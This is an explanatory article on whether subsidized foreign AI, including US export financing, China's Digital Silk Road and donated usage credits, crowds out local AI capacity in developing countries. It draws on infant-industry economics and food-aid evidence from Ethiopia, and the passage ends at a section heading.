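# Does subsidized foreign AI weaken developing countries' own AI capacity?

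## What is being subsidized, and what would count as crowding out?

Subsidized artificial intelligence (AI) means AI models, computing or services supplied to a country free, below cost or on easier finance than the market offers. Companies, foundations and governments now provide it across much of the developing world. Development economists have long asked whether food aid and donated goods add to what a country can do for itself or replace it. The same question applies to subsidized AI and its effect on local AI capacity, which is a country's own ability to build, adapt, run and evaluate AI, including its firms, skilled people and data institutions.

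Suppose a foreign company offers a health ministry three years of free access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Nurses in rural clinics could ask it about symptoms and doses. A firm in the capital, with a dozen engineers, is building its own model in the national language and has been counting on the ministry as its first large customer. The local model gets more medical questions wrong, though it handles the way patients there describe pain better. If the ministry takes the offer, the nurses have a better tool this year. The firm may close, or it may drop its model, keep its engineers, sell a clinical service that runs on the foreign model, and end up larger than it would have been.

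### Training, running and fine-tuning

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, chips in a data center process an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters until the model predicts the text well. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use it. For the most advanced systems, training costs billions of dollars, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

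Running the model costs little per question, but every answer uses chip time and electricity, so the cost continues as long as people use it. Fine-tuning means taking a model that somebody else has trained and training it further on a much smaller set of examples, say ten thousand clinic conversations in the national language. The compute for fine-tuning (the chips and data centers used to train and run models) costs little. The examples cost more because nurses have to collect them and doctors have to check them.

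The average cost of an answer is F/Q + c, where F is the cost of training the model, c is the cost of running it for one answer, and Q is the number of answers. If the local firm spends $2 million on training and one cent per answer to run the model, its average cost falls from 21 cents at 10 million answers to 1.2 cents at a billion. The foreign company has already trained its model for paying customers elsewhere, so giving the ministry free access costs it only c per answer, while the local firm also has to recover F.

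### Five forms of provision

Consumer giveaways let individuals use a paid product for free, as with the chatbot plans that US companies have offered in India. Usage credits are prepaid or donated amounts that an organization, such as a hospital or start-up, can spend only on one provider's service. The partnership between the Gates Foundation and Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, is an example. Both kinds of subsidy cover the cost of running a model, usually for a limited time.

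In government export finance, a state bank lends to a foreign buyer, or guarantees a commercial loan, so that the buyer can afford an exporter's goods. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), the US government's export credit agency, reported giving a guarantee of this kind to Cybastion, a US company with digital infrastructure projects in Africa. In a co-financed data center, a foreign lender or company shares the cost of a local facility that houses servers. Senegal's national data center at Diamniadio, which opened in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, is an example, though it predates the current wave of AI.

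Open-weight releases are an unusual case because they aren't aimed at a particular country, so it is hard to call them a subsidy to anyone in particular. The developer pays to train the model and publishes its parameters, which anyone can download, modify and run at their own expense. Users keep their copy even if they fall out with the developer. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly cover 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, though Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) acknowledge in *The Other AI Race* that some of this may be bold marketing. Such releases may affect the prices local developers can charge as much as any aid program does.

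### The American export program

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out its terms. Groups of companies offer a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines and labeling, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or agriculture. US officials then present the packages to foreign buyers as a menu. Each group's lead company must be American. Generally, at least 51 percent of the hardware's value must be US content, and Americans must own at least 51 percent of the entity that holds the rights to the model.

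In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the models or most of the hardware layer in a package for its home country, if Commerce finds that this serves the US national interest. Local firms may also join as implementation partners, doing installation, integration, training and maintenance. Proposals may include workforce training but don't have to. A package can therefore contain a lot of local work or almost none, and the rules do little to encourage either.

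The program supplies hardly any money. Designation brings introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licenses and referral to federal lenders, but it doesn't guarantee a loan or a license. A group chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates the financing, according to the International Trade Administration (2025). EXIM has gone furthest of the lenders, launching an initiative named ExportAI on May 21, 2026. The initiative became ExportSI after an executive order of September 29 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, and the wider program is now the American SI Exports Program. The initiative offers EXIM's usual direct loans, loan guarantees and insurance, with looser limits on foreign content. Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) contrasts these with direct subsidies. They still fit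 the definition of subsidized provision wherever their terms are better than a commercial bank would offer for the same risk. The subsidy is the difference between what the bank would charge and what EXIM charges, which is far smaller than the face value of the loan.

These sums are spending limits more than commitments. EXIM may have up to $135 billion outstanding and had $34.1 billion, according to *Promoting the Stack*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries, had about $11 billion left under its $60 billion limit. IAPS judged that even if both agencies spent all of it on AI, it would not greatly increase the finance available to US companies. At the launch, EXIM (2026) spoke of "potentially billions." As of mid-2026 it had not disclosed any customers, allocation or interest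 rates, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. EXIM also requires a reasonable assurance of repayment, which probably rules out many of the poorest buyers.

The stated motives are commercial and strategic. Commerce wants to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from adversaries, and EXIM also cites American jobs. In the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the aim as sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world." He has defended the full-stack format by arguing that governments in the Global South struggle to navigate what the US industry sells, while Chinese companies offer turnkey packages. IAPS noted that this format is in tension with the administration's wish for allies to build on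 American technology, because a package that runs from the chips to the finished application leaves them little to build.

Companies had filed 78 applications by the time the first window closed on June 30, 2026, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16, Commerce designated the first 33 packages. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

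Designation as one of the 33 consortia is not an export contract. Each proposal had to name at least one target country or bloc but did not need a buyer. Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) that a second route opened on November 30 for single deals, which need not include every layer. The big sale that month was to Qatar, a rich country, under a separate government agreement through which the Commerce Department (2026) will allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips. As of early December 2026, the program is a list of offers with some credit to support sales, and its effect on a poor country's health ministry can only be forecast.

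### China's Digital Silk Road

The Digital Silk Road, which began in 2015, is the digital branch of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of lending and construction abroad. It covers telecom networks, undersea cables and data centers, and more recently cloud services and AI. State policy banks lend to the host government, usually without asking for economic or political reforms, and a Chinese company builds the system. Lu and Winter-Levy add that Chinese technology companies, especially Huawei, also receive tens of billions of dollars in grants, credit and tax breaks at home, which help them sell cheaply abroad. The Chinese government publishes no total for the Digital Silk Road, and outside estimates vary depending on which projects they include.

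China's official motive is development. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called on China to "help Global South countries enhance their technological capabilities." Lu and Winter-Levy, who want Washington to compete harder, think China is also seeking markets and influence, particularly as Western markets become less certain for Chinese firms.

Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly tend to charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Lu and Winter-Levy attribute part of that gap to price wars among Chinese firms with similar products, rather than to subsidy. Low prices put the same pressure on a local developer whether they come from competition or a state grant, but only the grant is something a government chose and could withdraw.

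### Defining crowding out

Crowding out is local activity without the subsidy minus local activity with it. If the result is negative, the subsidy has crowded local activity in. Only one of the two quantities can be observed. The other, the counterfactual, has to be estimated, and many arguments on this subject mistakenly use last year's figure instead. Suppose a country has 200 AI engineers when free access begins and 300 three years later. If the number would otherwise have reached 400, the subsidy crowded out 100 jobs even though the sector grew. If it would have stalled at 250, the subsidy crowded in 50.

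How large crowding out looks also depends on what it is divided by. Suppose that without the free foreign model, nurses would put 300,000 questions a year to the local firm's tool. With it, they put a million to the foreign model and 100,000 to the local tool. Crowding out is 200,000 questions. That is a fifth of the foreign model's use, and the other four-fifths is new activity. It is also two-thirds of the business the local firm would otherwise have had. A donor could cite the first fraction and the firm's owner the second without disagreeing about the facts.

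A market without the subsidy may still have foreign AI. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the American program could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. In those cases the subsidy changes nothing for local firms, even if the foreign product hurts them. IAPS raises the opposite possibility, that US companies would otherwise neglect poorer economies because they offer less revenue. In those markets the subsidy would bring in a competitor. EXIM describes its guarantee to Cybastion as instrumental to the deal, but a lender's own account is weak evidence that its support was necessary.

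The American subsidy may crowd out a Chinese exporter rather than a local firm, and the program's rules make this likely. Commerce gives most weight to markets where American engagement can sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern," a legal category that includes China. If the ministry would otherwise have bought the Chinese package, the local firm loses the contract either way.

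### What there is to crowd out

The World Bank sorts developing countries' AI options into three steps: adopt, adapt and advance. Adopting means using AI tools as sold. Adapting means fitting them to local languages, institutions and data. Advancing means building frontier models and the infrastructure that powers them. Each step takes more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before, and the Bank expects developing countries to benefit most from adapting.

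The World Bank says that advancing AI is not a realistic goal for most developing countries in the near future. A few economies produce nearly all the leading models, and the projected capital spending of the biggest US cloud companies exceeds the national output of many countries. Use has spread much further than production. Half a year after ChatGPT launched, about half of its worldwide traffic came from middle-income countries, whereas the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income ones. The World Bank also sees a benefit in this concentration, since a country can customize a model without first paying billions to create one. But it warns that this option may not last, because the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

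Most countries, then, would build almost no frontier models of their own even without subsidized foreign AI, so a subsidy has little there to crowd out. It could crowd out adaptation and the building of modest national-language models like the one in the ministry's capital. Those models don't fit neatly into the three steps.

Subsidized foreign AI can strengthen some parts of local capacity while weakening others. Local models are the most exposed, because a free foreign model competes with them directly. If a local firm's engineers stop training their own model and learn to fine-tune and test the foreign one, the country loses a model but may gain better engineers. If they leave for the foreign company's head office, it loses both. Local capacity also includes the institutions that collect, check and maintain data such as clinical records, speech recordings and test questions in the national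 language. A foreign supplier strengthens them when it pays a health ministry to assemble a test set, but if it keeps the questions nurses ask its model on its own servers, the ministry may end up knowing less about its clinics than the supplier does. A study that counts only start-ups, or only models, will miss most of these effects.

### Lost activity, dependence and lost welfare

People who object to subsidized AI often treat three complaints as one: that local activity has fallen, that the country has become dependent, and that it is worse off. Any of them can be true without the others.

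A buyer depends on a foreign supplier if losing that supplier, or paying it more, would do serious harm because no substitute is ready. A ministry can become wholly dependent without any crowding out if no local firm existed or was on the way. Crowding out can also happen without dependence on the model's supplier, since a free open-weight model that the ministry runs on its own machines may still cause the local firm to close, but no supplier can switch the model off. The ministry may still depend on foreign suppliers for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published three days after Commerce named its 33 packages, requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

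National welfare is the broadest of the three because it includes the effects on patients. Suppose the free model provides care worth $10 million a year more than the local tool would have, and the local firm's closure costs the country $1 million a year in lost profits and lower wages for its former staff. Suppose also that a sudden cutoff would do $40 million of damage and has probability p in any year. The expected net gain is then 10 − 1 − 40p million dollars a year. At a 5 percent risk, the country is on average $7 million a year better off, even though it has lost a firm and become dependent on the foreign model. The gain disappears once the risk reaches 22.5 percent.

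These numbers are invented, and the $1 million is the most open to dispute. It is right only if the firm was worth no more than it earned. The true loss is larger, possibly by a lot, if the firm's engineers would have gone on to build cheap tools for schools and courts, or if a local alternative would have kept the foreign supplier's price down after the three free years.

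## How could cheap foreign AI shrink local capacity, or enlarge it?

Most of the harm people fear from a free foreign model begins when a local firm loses a sale. Whether the loss lasts depends on what then happens to the firm's costs, customers, engineers and expected public funding. Cheap AI can also enlarge local capacity, because some local firms build their products with it.

### Lost sales and lost practice

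The ministry's local firm spends $2 million on training and one cent on running the model for each answer, so its average cost is 3 cents if it sells 100 million answers. If a free rival takes four-fifths of those sales, the average cost rises to 11 cents, while customers have a reason to pay less. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) identifies significant economies of scale in foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products. These economies of scale may push the market toward a few suppliers even without a subsidy.

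The firm also loses the chance to learn by doing, which means lowering its costs or improving its product by making and selling more. The makers of a clinical tool improve it by seeing which questions it gets wrong, and they can't see the questions that nurses ask somebody else's model.

*When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz 2005) models a local industry whose unit cost falls as its cumulative output grows, until it matures, while the foreign industry's cost stays constant. If somebody will buy the local product at its starting cost, the industry sells a little, its costs fall, and it sells more. If nobody will, it never starts, however much its costs would have fallen. Because the two products are substitutes, a cheaper foreign product can lower, but never raise, the highest price anyone will pay for the local one. A subsidy to the foreign product can therefore prevent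 a local industry from starting when it otherwise would have.

Melitz assumes that local firms learn everything from each other and nothing from abroad, which he calls a simplification. This only partly fits AI, because engineers anywhere can read published research and study open-weight models. A country that trains fewer models of its own therefore doesn't lose all the knowledge that goes with training them. It is much harder to learn from abroad what nurses in one country ask and how they word their questions.

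### Switching costs

A switching cost is the money, time or data a user loses by changing supplier. It is small for a nurse who has learned to phrase questions for one chatbot, but larger for a software company that has built a hospital system around one model, because its engineers know how that model fails and have written their tests and workarounds for it.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple condition for when a deployer, meaning a firm that adapts somebody else's model for its own users, stays with its first developer. The deployer uses one developer's model in a first period, and a rival developer enters in a second. The deployer stays if kQ ≥ η, where Q is how much it used the first model, k is how much each unit of use lowers the cost of adapting that model again, and η is how much the first developer has published that also makes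 the rival's model easier to adapt. The deployer stays because it has become good at using the first model, even though nobody charges a fee for leaving.

A few free years raise Q for the foreign model and keep it at zero for the local one. When the subsidy ends, the local model has to beat the foreign one by more than k, the effort of learning to use it. That effort varies a lot. Xu and colleagues contrast a coding assistant whose tests closely fit one model family with a standardized workflow that works with any model, where k would be close to zero.

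### Engineers' pay and public budgets

People who can train or adapt a model are scarce in most poor countries. When a foreign supplier opens an office or a donor funds a large project, the new employer hires from the same small pool as local firms. A local firm with a dozen engineers at $30,000 each pays them $360,000 a year. If the new employer pushes pay up by half, the firm must find another $180,000 a year without earning more from its customers.

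In a similar effect called Dutch disease, a boom in one sector, typically a natural resource, draws labor and capital away from other sectors and raises their costs. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, doubt that the comparison holds for AI in general, because AI tends to displace workers instead of increasing demand for them. The engineers who install and adapt it are a likely exception. Their higher pay is a cost to their employers but income to citizens, and it may bring more students into the field, though not within a year or two.

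Free foreign AI can give a government a sensible reason to stop funding local AI work. Suppose a health ministry has set aside $500,000 to build a set of medical test questions in the national language. A donor then offers a free model with its own evaluation, and the ministry spends the money on ambulances instead. The country may be no worse off overall, but it has no test set, and the ministry may not restore the funding when the donor leaves. Private buyers behave similarly. Xu and colleagues cite research on Malawi in which subsidized fertilizer partly displaced commercial purchases.

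### Cheap AI as an input

For a company selling a clinical service, a crop-advice line or a bookkeeping app, the foreign model is an input. Suppose the company charges 10 cents a consultation, pays 4 cents for the model and spends 5 cents on everything else, leaving a profit of one cent. If usage credits cut the model's cost to one cent, the profit rises to 4 cents, and the company can launch services that would have lost money before. Sarvam, an Indian model developer that has complained of dumping, competes with the subsidized model, while a nearby start-up may be building on it.

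Local firms are well placed to do the adapting that the World Bank recommends, and plenty of adaptation is already happening. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The count is worldwide and many of the derivatives may have no users, so it is evidence that cheap models encourage adaptation but only weak evidence that poor countries gain businesses from it. Studies finding that cheaper imported parts helped local manufacturers give more direct evidence of such gains, though they concern a different product.

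The extra margin lasts only as long as the credits. A company that has cut its price to 7 cents because of them will lose 2 cents on every consultation when the model's price returns to 4 cents. The foreign supplier could also start selling the finished service itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a country buys 10 million units a year of some AI service, whatever the price. A foreign supplier sells it at $7 a unit. A local firm with an equally good product could match that price and take the whole market. Its unit cost would be $10 in the first year and, because it learns, $4 in every later year. The interest rate is 10 percent, and first-year amounts are not discounted.

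If a subsidy from abroad then cut the foreign price to $2 for three years, the firm would have to match that price too. The last two columns show the country's gain from the subsidy if the firm stays out, compared with having a local firm and no subsidy.

| Year | Firm's profit, foreign price always $7 | Firm's profit, foreign price $2 for three years | Country's gain, price then returns to $7 | Country's gain, price then rises to $13 |
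|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | −80 | +80 | +80 |
| 2 | +30 | −20 | +20 | +20 |
| 3 | +30 | −20 | +20 | +20 |
| 4 | +30 | +30 | −30 | −90 |
| Four years, today's value | +45 | −92 | +92 | +47 |

An investor who looks four years ahead enters if there is no subsidy, making about $45 million, but stays out if there is one, because entering would lose about $92 million.

An investor with no time limit would still enter. Three bad years cost about $115 million in today's value, but a profit of $30 million a year forever after is worth about $248 million, for a net gain of $133 million. This is the classic objection to protecting new industries. If later profits repay the early losses, a patient investor will bear those losses without help. That holds only if investors can wait and borrow cheaply. At interest rates above roughly 19 percent, entering in year one loses money even with no time limit,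 and a start-up in a poor country may well face such rates.

The country as a whole gains $80 million in year one, because users save $50 million and the country avoids the firm's $30 million loss. In years two and three, users still save $50 million a year, but the country forgoes $30 million of local profit, so it gains $20 million a year. If the price returns to $7 from year four, the country loses only the local profit, and the earlier gain is used up in about year ten. If the price rises to $13, users also pay $60 million a year more than they would have, and the gain is used up in year five.

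Both dates assume that the local firm never comes back, but nothing in the example so far explains why it wouldn't. An investor who would have entered at $7 in year one should be just as willing to enter at $7 in year four. The subsidy would then only delay the firm, and the country would end up permanently better off by about $70 million. A patient investor would also prefer to wait, since entering in year four is worth about $203 million in today's value, compared with $133 million for competing through the subsidy.

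So the case against the subsidy depends on what stops the firm from returning, which could be one of the other channels. At a price of $7, a four-year investor could spend up to its expected profit of $45 million on getting back in, or about $4.50 for each unit the market buys in a year. If customers need more than that to switch, or if the engineers have scattered and the first-year cost is now above $14.50, the investor stays out. At $13, the investor would expect about $254 million, so the foreign supplier could keep the price there only with very high switching costs or a reputation for cutting its price whenever a rival appears. The reputation seems more worrying to me-too investors in a small market, because one round of subsidy, without much spending, may be enough to make people expect another.

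The example omits effects on both sides. Real users would buy more at $2 than at $7, so their gain would be larger than $50 million. The firm's value would also exceed its profit if other local firms learned from it.

### The tests for protecting a new industry

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill argued that most protection was pure loss. But he accepted a temporary import tax to establish an industry that suits the country, if foreign rivals' only advantage is that they started earlier. There must be good reason to expect the industry to manage later without the tax, which should shrink over time. The economist Charles Francis Bastable added that the eventual gains must exceed the cost of the protection. As the trade economist Arvind Panagariya explains in The 1991 Project's *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade*, an industry can become profitable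 and still never earn back what the country lost by protecting it.

The firm in the example passes Mill's test if the foreign price is going back to $7, because its own cost falls to $4, but it fails if the price will stay at $2. A poor country's frontier model would almost certainly fail, since the foreign developer spreads its training cost over users worldwide. A speech model for a language that foreign developers neglect has a better chance of passing.

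Bastable's test is harder to pass. If the government keeps the subsidized product out for three years, the country gives up about $115 million in today's value and gains $30 million a year from year four, breaking even in year ten. A model trained today will be obsolete long before then, so breaking even depends on the firm's skills lasting that long. The calculation also assumes that without protection there would never be a local firm. If the firm could start in year four anyway, protection would cost the country about $70 million with no added benefit.

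Even when an industry passes both tests, protecting it is justified only if there is some reason why private investors won't fund it. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, pointed to industries that repay the community but not their first investors. Mill had the same case in mind when he wrote that investors shouldn't be expected to lose money "in order that their successors may be benefited by their ruin." In AI, the successors might be three start-ups founded by engineers who trained at a firm that later failed. Melitz builds his model on this kind of spillover, and even there protection isn't always worthwhile. Its value depends on how much the industry can learn, how fast, and how closely the foreign product substitutes for the local one.

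Economists generally prefer a production subsidy to a tariff because a tariff also makes users pay more. In Melitz's model, the right subsidy per unit never exceeds the gap between the industry's current cost and its mature cost. For the firm in the example, against an unsubsidized price of $7, that would be at most $6 a unit in year one and nothing later. Against a foreign price of $2, the subsidy would cost more, but the government wouldn't need to protect the whole market. It could buy a tenth of the country's use from the local firm at cost, paying $2 a unit as a customer and the rest as a subsidy. Keeping the firm in business this way for three years would cost about $11 million in present value, and nine-tenths of users would still have the cheap foreign product. This works only if the firm can learn what it needs from a tenth of the sales.

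There are reasons to be cautious about protecting newcomers even where they face a real barrier. A new medical tool, for example, has no reputation, and a ministry can't judge it without trying it. Grossman (1987), in *Infant-Industry Protection Reconsidered*, studied latecomers with this handicap and found that protection often made the welfare loss worse. In a review of the evidence, Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare found little sign that countries benefit from policies that distort prices to capture spillovers.

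### AI as a priced import

Athey and Scott Morton model an economy that buys AI from abroad at a price the seller sets. It has two sectors, neither of which exports. Only one sector, made up of many competing firms, can use AI, and each firm adopts it fully or not at all. A firm that adopts AI keeps some skilled workers, stops employing unskilled ones, and pays the foreign supplier a per-unit usage fee and perhaps an access fee. The displaced workers move to the other sector, where each additional worker adds less output than the last, so their wages fall.

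They show that welfare with AI, divided by welfare without it, equals

(m₀/m₁)^α × (K/(K+f))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1+α/(σ−1)).

The first term is the fall in unit cost in the AI-using sector, from m₀ to m₁, where α is that sector's share of spending. The middle term reflects the number of firms. K is the fixed cost each firm pays at home, f is the access fee it pays abroad, and σ measures how readily buyers swap one firm's product for another's. The last term is the change in national income, from Y₀ to Y₁, net of payments to the foreign supplier. If α = 0.5 and σ = 3, an access fee as large as the domestic fixed cost would halve the number of firms at a given income, and the middle term alone would cut welfare by about 16 percent.

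When the fees are low, the country as a whole usually gains: costs fall, income rises and more firms can afford to enter. This is a formal version of the input channel. Unskilled workers may still lose. The "double harm" comes when the supplier then raises its price. A slightly higher fee doesn't lead any firm to rehire the displaced workers, so they keep their low wages and now pay more for what they buy. In a standard model, by contrast, a more expensive machine helps the workers it replaced because firms hire some of them back. The double harm occurs only if the AI-using sector is a large enough share of spending, and unskilled workers can escape the second harm if the other sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions.

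A foreign monopolist that charges two fees for its AI can raise them until a firm would be no better off using the AI than going back to employing people. If the government caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. Both payments leave the country, whereas a local supplier's profits would largely be spent at home.

In the model, AI is imported by assumption, so there is no local developer for a subsidy to crowd out. The model is relevant here mainly for what it implies about the price of AI after a cheap period. Athey and Scott Morton discuss the loss of local producers only as a subject for further research. They argue that if a country loses production that is costly to rebuild, it has less to fall back on when it bargains over the price of AI. This is how the $7 in the worked example could become $13. They call their models deliberately stylized, with a single AI industry, two sectors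 and no exports, and they note that open models or fast-following competitors might keep prices down.

Catherine Tucker, the MIT economist who discussed their paper at a conference, objected in the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Monetizing AI* (2025) that the worry depends on AI companies charging a monthly subscription whose price can rise without limit. In the late 1990s, people feared that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a prominent place in its web browser, but advertising ended up paying for most of the web. If AI companies do sell subscriptions, she would look for switching costs and barriers to entry, though she thinks predictions about how hard it would be to enter this market have so far been badly wrong. If they sell mainly to businesses, she expects the firms that use the models to be local, and then what matters is how much the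 suppliers compete.

Her objection has a downside for a local developer. If advertising keeps the foreign price at $2 forever, users never face a later price rise, and in the worked example the country is ahead by $20 million every year after the first. But the local model developer, whose cost never falls below $4, is out of business for good. A temporary subsidy would leave it some hope of returning.

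### When a subsidy raises the fee

Xu and colleagues also ask what a developer does when a government pays part of its customers' bills. The developer chooses whether to charge a high or low fee and how open to make its model. If the deployer's experience ties it only weakly to the model, the developer charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the deployer will leave for the rival. If the tie is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder. If the tie is stronger still, it charges the low fee, because heavy early use makes the deployer more likely to stay and pay later. A company's free credits for start-ups look a lot like this low-fee strategy.

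If the government reimburses the deployer for part of each use, the developer still collects its full fee. The subsidy also increases use, and each extra use earns the developer more at the high fee than at the low one. A developer that would only just have chosen the low fee therefore goes back to the high one. In Xu and colleagues' illustrative numbers, the fee rises from 0.8 to 2.5, so even with a subsidy of 0.5 the deployer pays 2.0 per use instead of 0.8. The developer also restricts openness, which makes the model harder to adapt. Adaptation falls in both periods, and welfare is lower even before counting the government's spending.

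This happens only when the subsidy is small and the developer would otherwise have picked the low fee by a narrow margin. Where the tie is weaker, a subsidy can lead the developer to open its model fully instead of restricting it, and then both developers, the deployer and the users all gain, before counting the cost of the subsidy. If the subsidy changes neither the fee nor the strategy, the deployer simply pays less.

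Forcing the developer to be fully open can backfire, because a developer with no hope of keeping the deployer has no reason to charge a low fee in the first period. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss from the higher fee exceeds the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model, because the developer may then not find a low fee worthwhile even without forced openness.

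The model has two periods and two possible fees. It assumes that the developers' AI systems are equally capable and that the rival always charges the low fee. Nobody has tested it on a real subsidy program. It covers payments tied to use, so it applies more directly to a foundation that buys credits for hospitals than to a state bank's loan for a data center. Such a foundation could ask the company what it would have charged the hospitals without the grant. If the company would have given them a deep discount but drops it once the foundation is paying, the grant has gone to the company.

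## Did food aid discourage local farming?

Economists have argued about the side effects of subsidized foreign supply since at least 1960, when the American economist Theodore Schultz wrote about food aid. Rich countries, above all the United States, were giving surplus grain to poorer ones. *Does Food Aid Really Discourage Food Production?* (Mohapatra, Barrett and colleagues, 1999) summarizes his worry that extra grain can lower local food prices, which gives local farmers less reason to grow food and may hold back the country's development. Local model developers now make much the same complaint about free AI. Researchers can check the complaint about grain against decades of harvest records, price data and household surveys.

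### Schultz's argument in numbers

Suppose a remote district grows and eats 100,000 bags of grain a year at $10 a bag and doesn't trade with anyone outside. For every dollar the price falls, buyers want 5,000 more bags and farmers grow 5,000 fewer. A donor ships in 20,000 bags a year and sells them in the market. The price falls to $8, at which buyers take 110,000 bags and farmers grow 90,000. Half of the aid adds to what people eat and half replaces local grain. Buyers gain about $210,000 a year, farmers lose about $190,000, and the donor has $160,000 from the sales to spend on something else.

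The result depends a lot on the details. If the donor gives the bags to families too poor to buy much grain, and three-quarters of the grain adds to what they would have eaten anyway, market demand falls by only 5,000 bags. The price falls to $9.50 and farmers still grow 97,500 bags. If good roads join the district to a national market many times its size, the price barely moves, because traders carry the surplus elsewhere. But if the donor sells the bags just after the harvest, when farmers already have 100,000 bags to sell, the price drops to $6.

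Whether food aid leads farmers to plant less depends on the prices they expect next year. Barrett (2006), in *Food Aid's Intended and Unintended Consequences*, cites research from Kenya suggesting that farmers choose their crops based on long-run price trends and ignore brief dips. A single emergency shipment should therefore reduce planting less than aid that arrives every year.

### What Ethiopian households did

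Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, food production per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell steeply while food aid rose nearly fivefold, which appears to support Schultz's argument. Abdulai, Barrett and Hoddinott (2005), in *Does food aid really have disincentive effects?*, looked for the same pattern among households in Ethiopia, Africa's largest recipient. They used the 1994 and 1995 rounds of a survey of about 1,500 rural households in 18 villages. In the raw data, households that received aid worked less, invested less in their farms and took less part in labor-sharing groups, and the gaps were large.

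The gaps between households that received food aid and those that didn't vanished once Abdulai and colleagues controlled for each household's size, land and location, and for the age, sex and education of its head. Officials sometimes give free food to people who can't work. A disabled farmer who receives grain will work less than a healthy neighbor who doesn't, but the disability is the reason for both the grain and the reduced work. Similarly, a drought both ruins a country's harvest and brings in aid. Estimates with suitable controls suggest that food aid may even have raised food production per person across Africa in the short term.

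Aid could raise production because poor farmers often can't afford to farm well. In Kenya's Baringo District, food-for-work projects, which pay people in food to build public works, ran in the lean season before the harvest. The projects left small farmers with enough money to buy fertilizer and hire help. Abdulai and colleagues also cite a road built through food-for-work in the Ethiopian lowlands. Within three years, people living along it had set up water mills and fruit plantations and gone back to spinning and weaving cotton.

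If aid lowers the price in the village market, however, it hurts both the farmers who receive it and their neighbors who don't, so comparing the two groups misses this harm. Abdulai and colleagues acknowledge that badly targeted aid could discourage farmers who receive none, but they think their Africa-wide results make a large effect of this kind unlikely in general.

Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann (2014), in *Does Food Aid Disrupt Local Food Market?*, followed the same survey through 2009 and estimated aid's effect on whether a household grew wheat separately from its effect on how much it grew. Because the survey interviewed the same households repeatedly, they could account for lasting differences it did not measure, such as connections to the officials who draw up the aid lists. The average amount of wheat aid lowered the probability that a household grew wheat by about 3 percent. Among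 households that grew wheat, aid had no significant effect on the quantity.

From 2004, aid also made wheat growers more likely to sell some of their crop, and in 2004 it made households less likely to buy wheat. That year, the Ethiopian government launched a large safety-net program and changed the rules for allocating aid. Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann suspect that more grain then went to households that didn't need it. Their method assumes that officials favored the same families throughout. Also, a family that stopped growing wheat may have planted something else. The researchers conclude that a large harmful effect on Ethiopian farming is probably not a concern.

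Their distinction between the two decisions is useful for AI. A farmer who drops wheat is one of millions, but a country may have only two or three firms training models. If a subsidy mainly affects whether a producer starts, a small change in the probability of starting can decide whether such a country has a local developer.

### What happened to prices

Ethiopia should be a hard test, because it has almost no commercial grain imports for wheat aid to displace. Levinsohn and McMillan (2005) point out in *Does Food Aid Harm the Poor?* that the aid should therefore push down the local price. In 1999 donors shipped in 663,000 tons of wheat, compared with a national crop of about 1.1 million tons.

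Tadesse and Shively (2009), in *Food aid, food prices and producer disincentives in Ethiopia*, compared aid shipments with monthly prices of three commodities in three markets from 1996 to 2006. Larger shipments were followed by lower producer and consumer prices the next year, but only for commodities that are also traded internationally. Shipments below 10 percent of domestic production appeared harmless, while larger ones showed signs of disrupting local markets. Ethiopia's food aid has ranged from 5 to 18 percent of its cereal production, so it has sometimes exceeded that level.

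Shively's later study with Arega, *Food aid, cash transfers and producer prices in Ethiopia* (2019), used monthly deliveries and prices for 37 zones over the four years from January 2007, whereas the earlier study had estimated monthly aid from annual totals. For wheat, maize and teff, a staple grain, food aid had either no visible correlation with later prices or a weak negative one. The season and the general trend mattered far more. The 10 percent threshold therefore comes from three markets, and the larger study has not clearly confirmed it. The larger study isn't conclusive either, because officials may send more aid to places where shortages have already raised prices, which would hide part of any fall in prices the aid causes.

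### Who buys grain and who sells it

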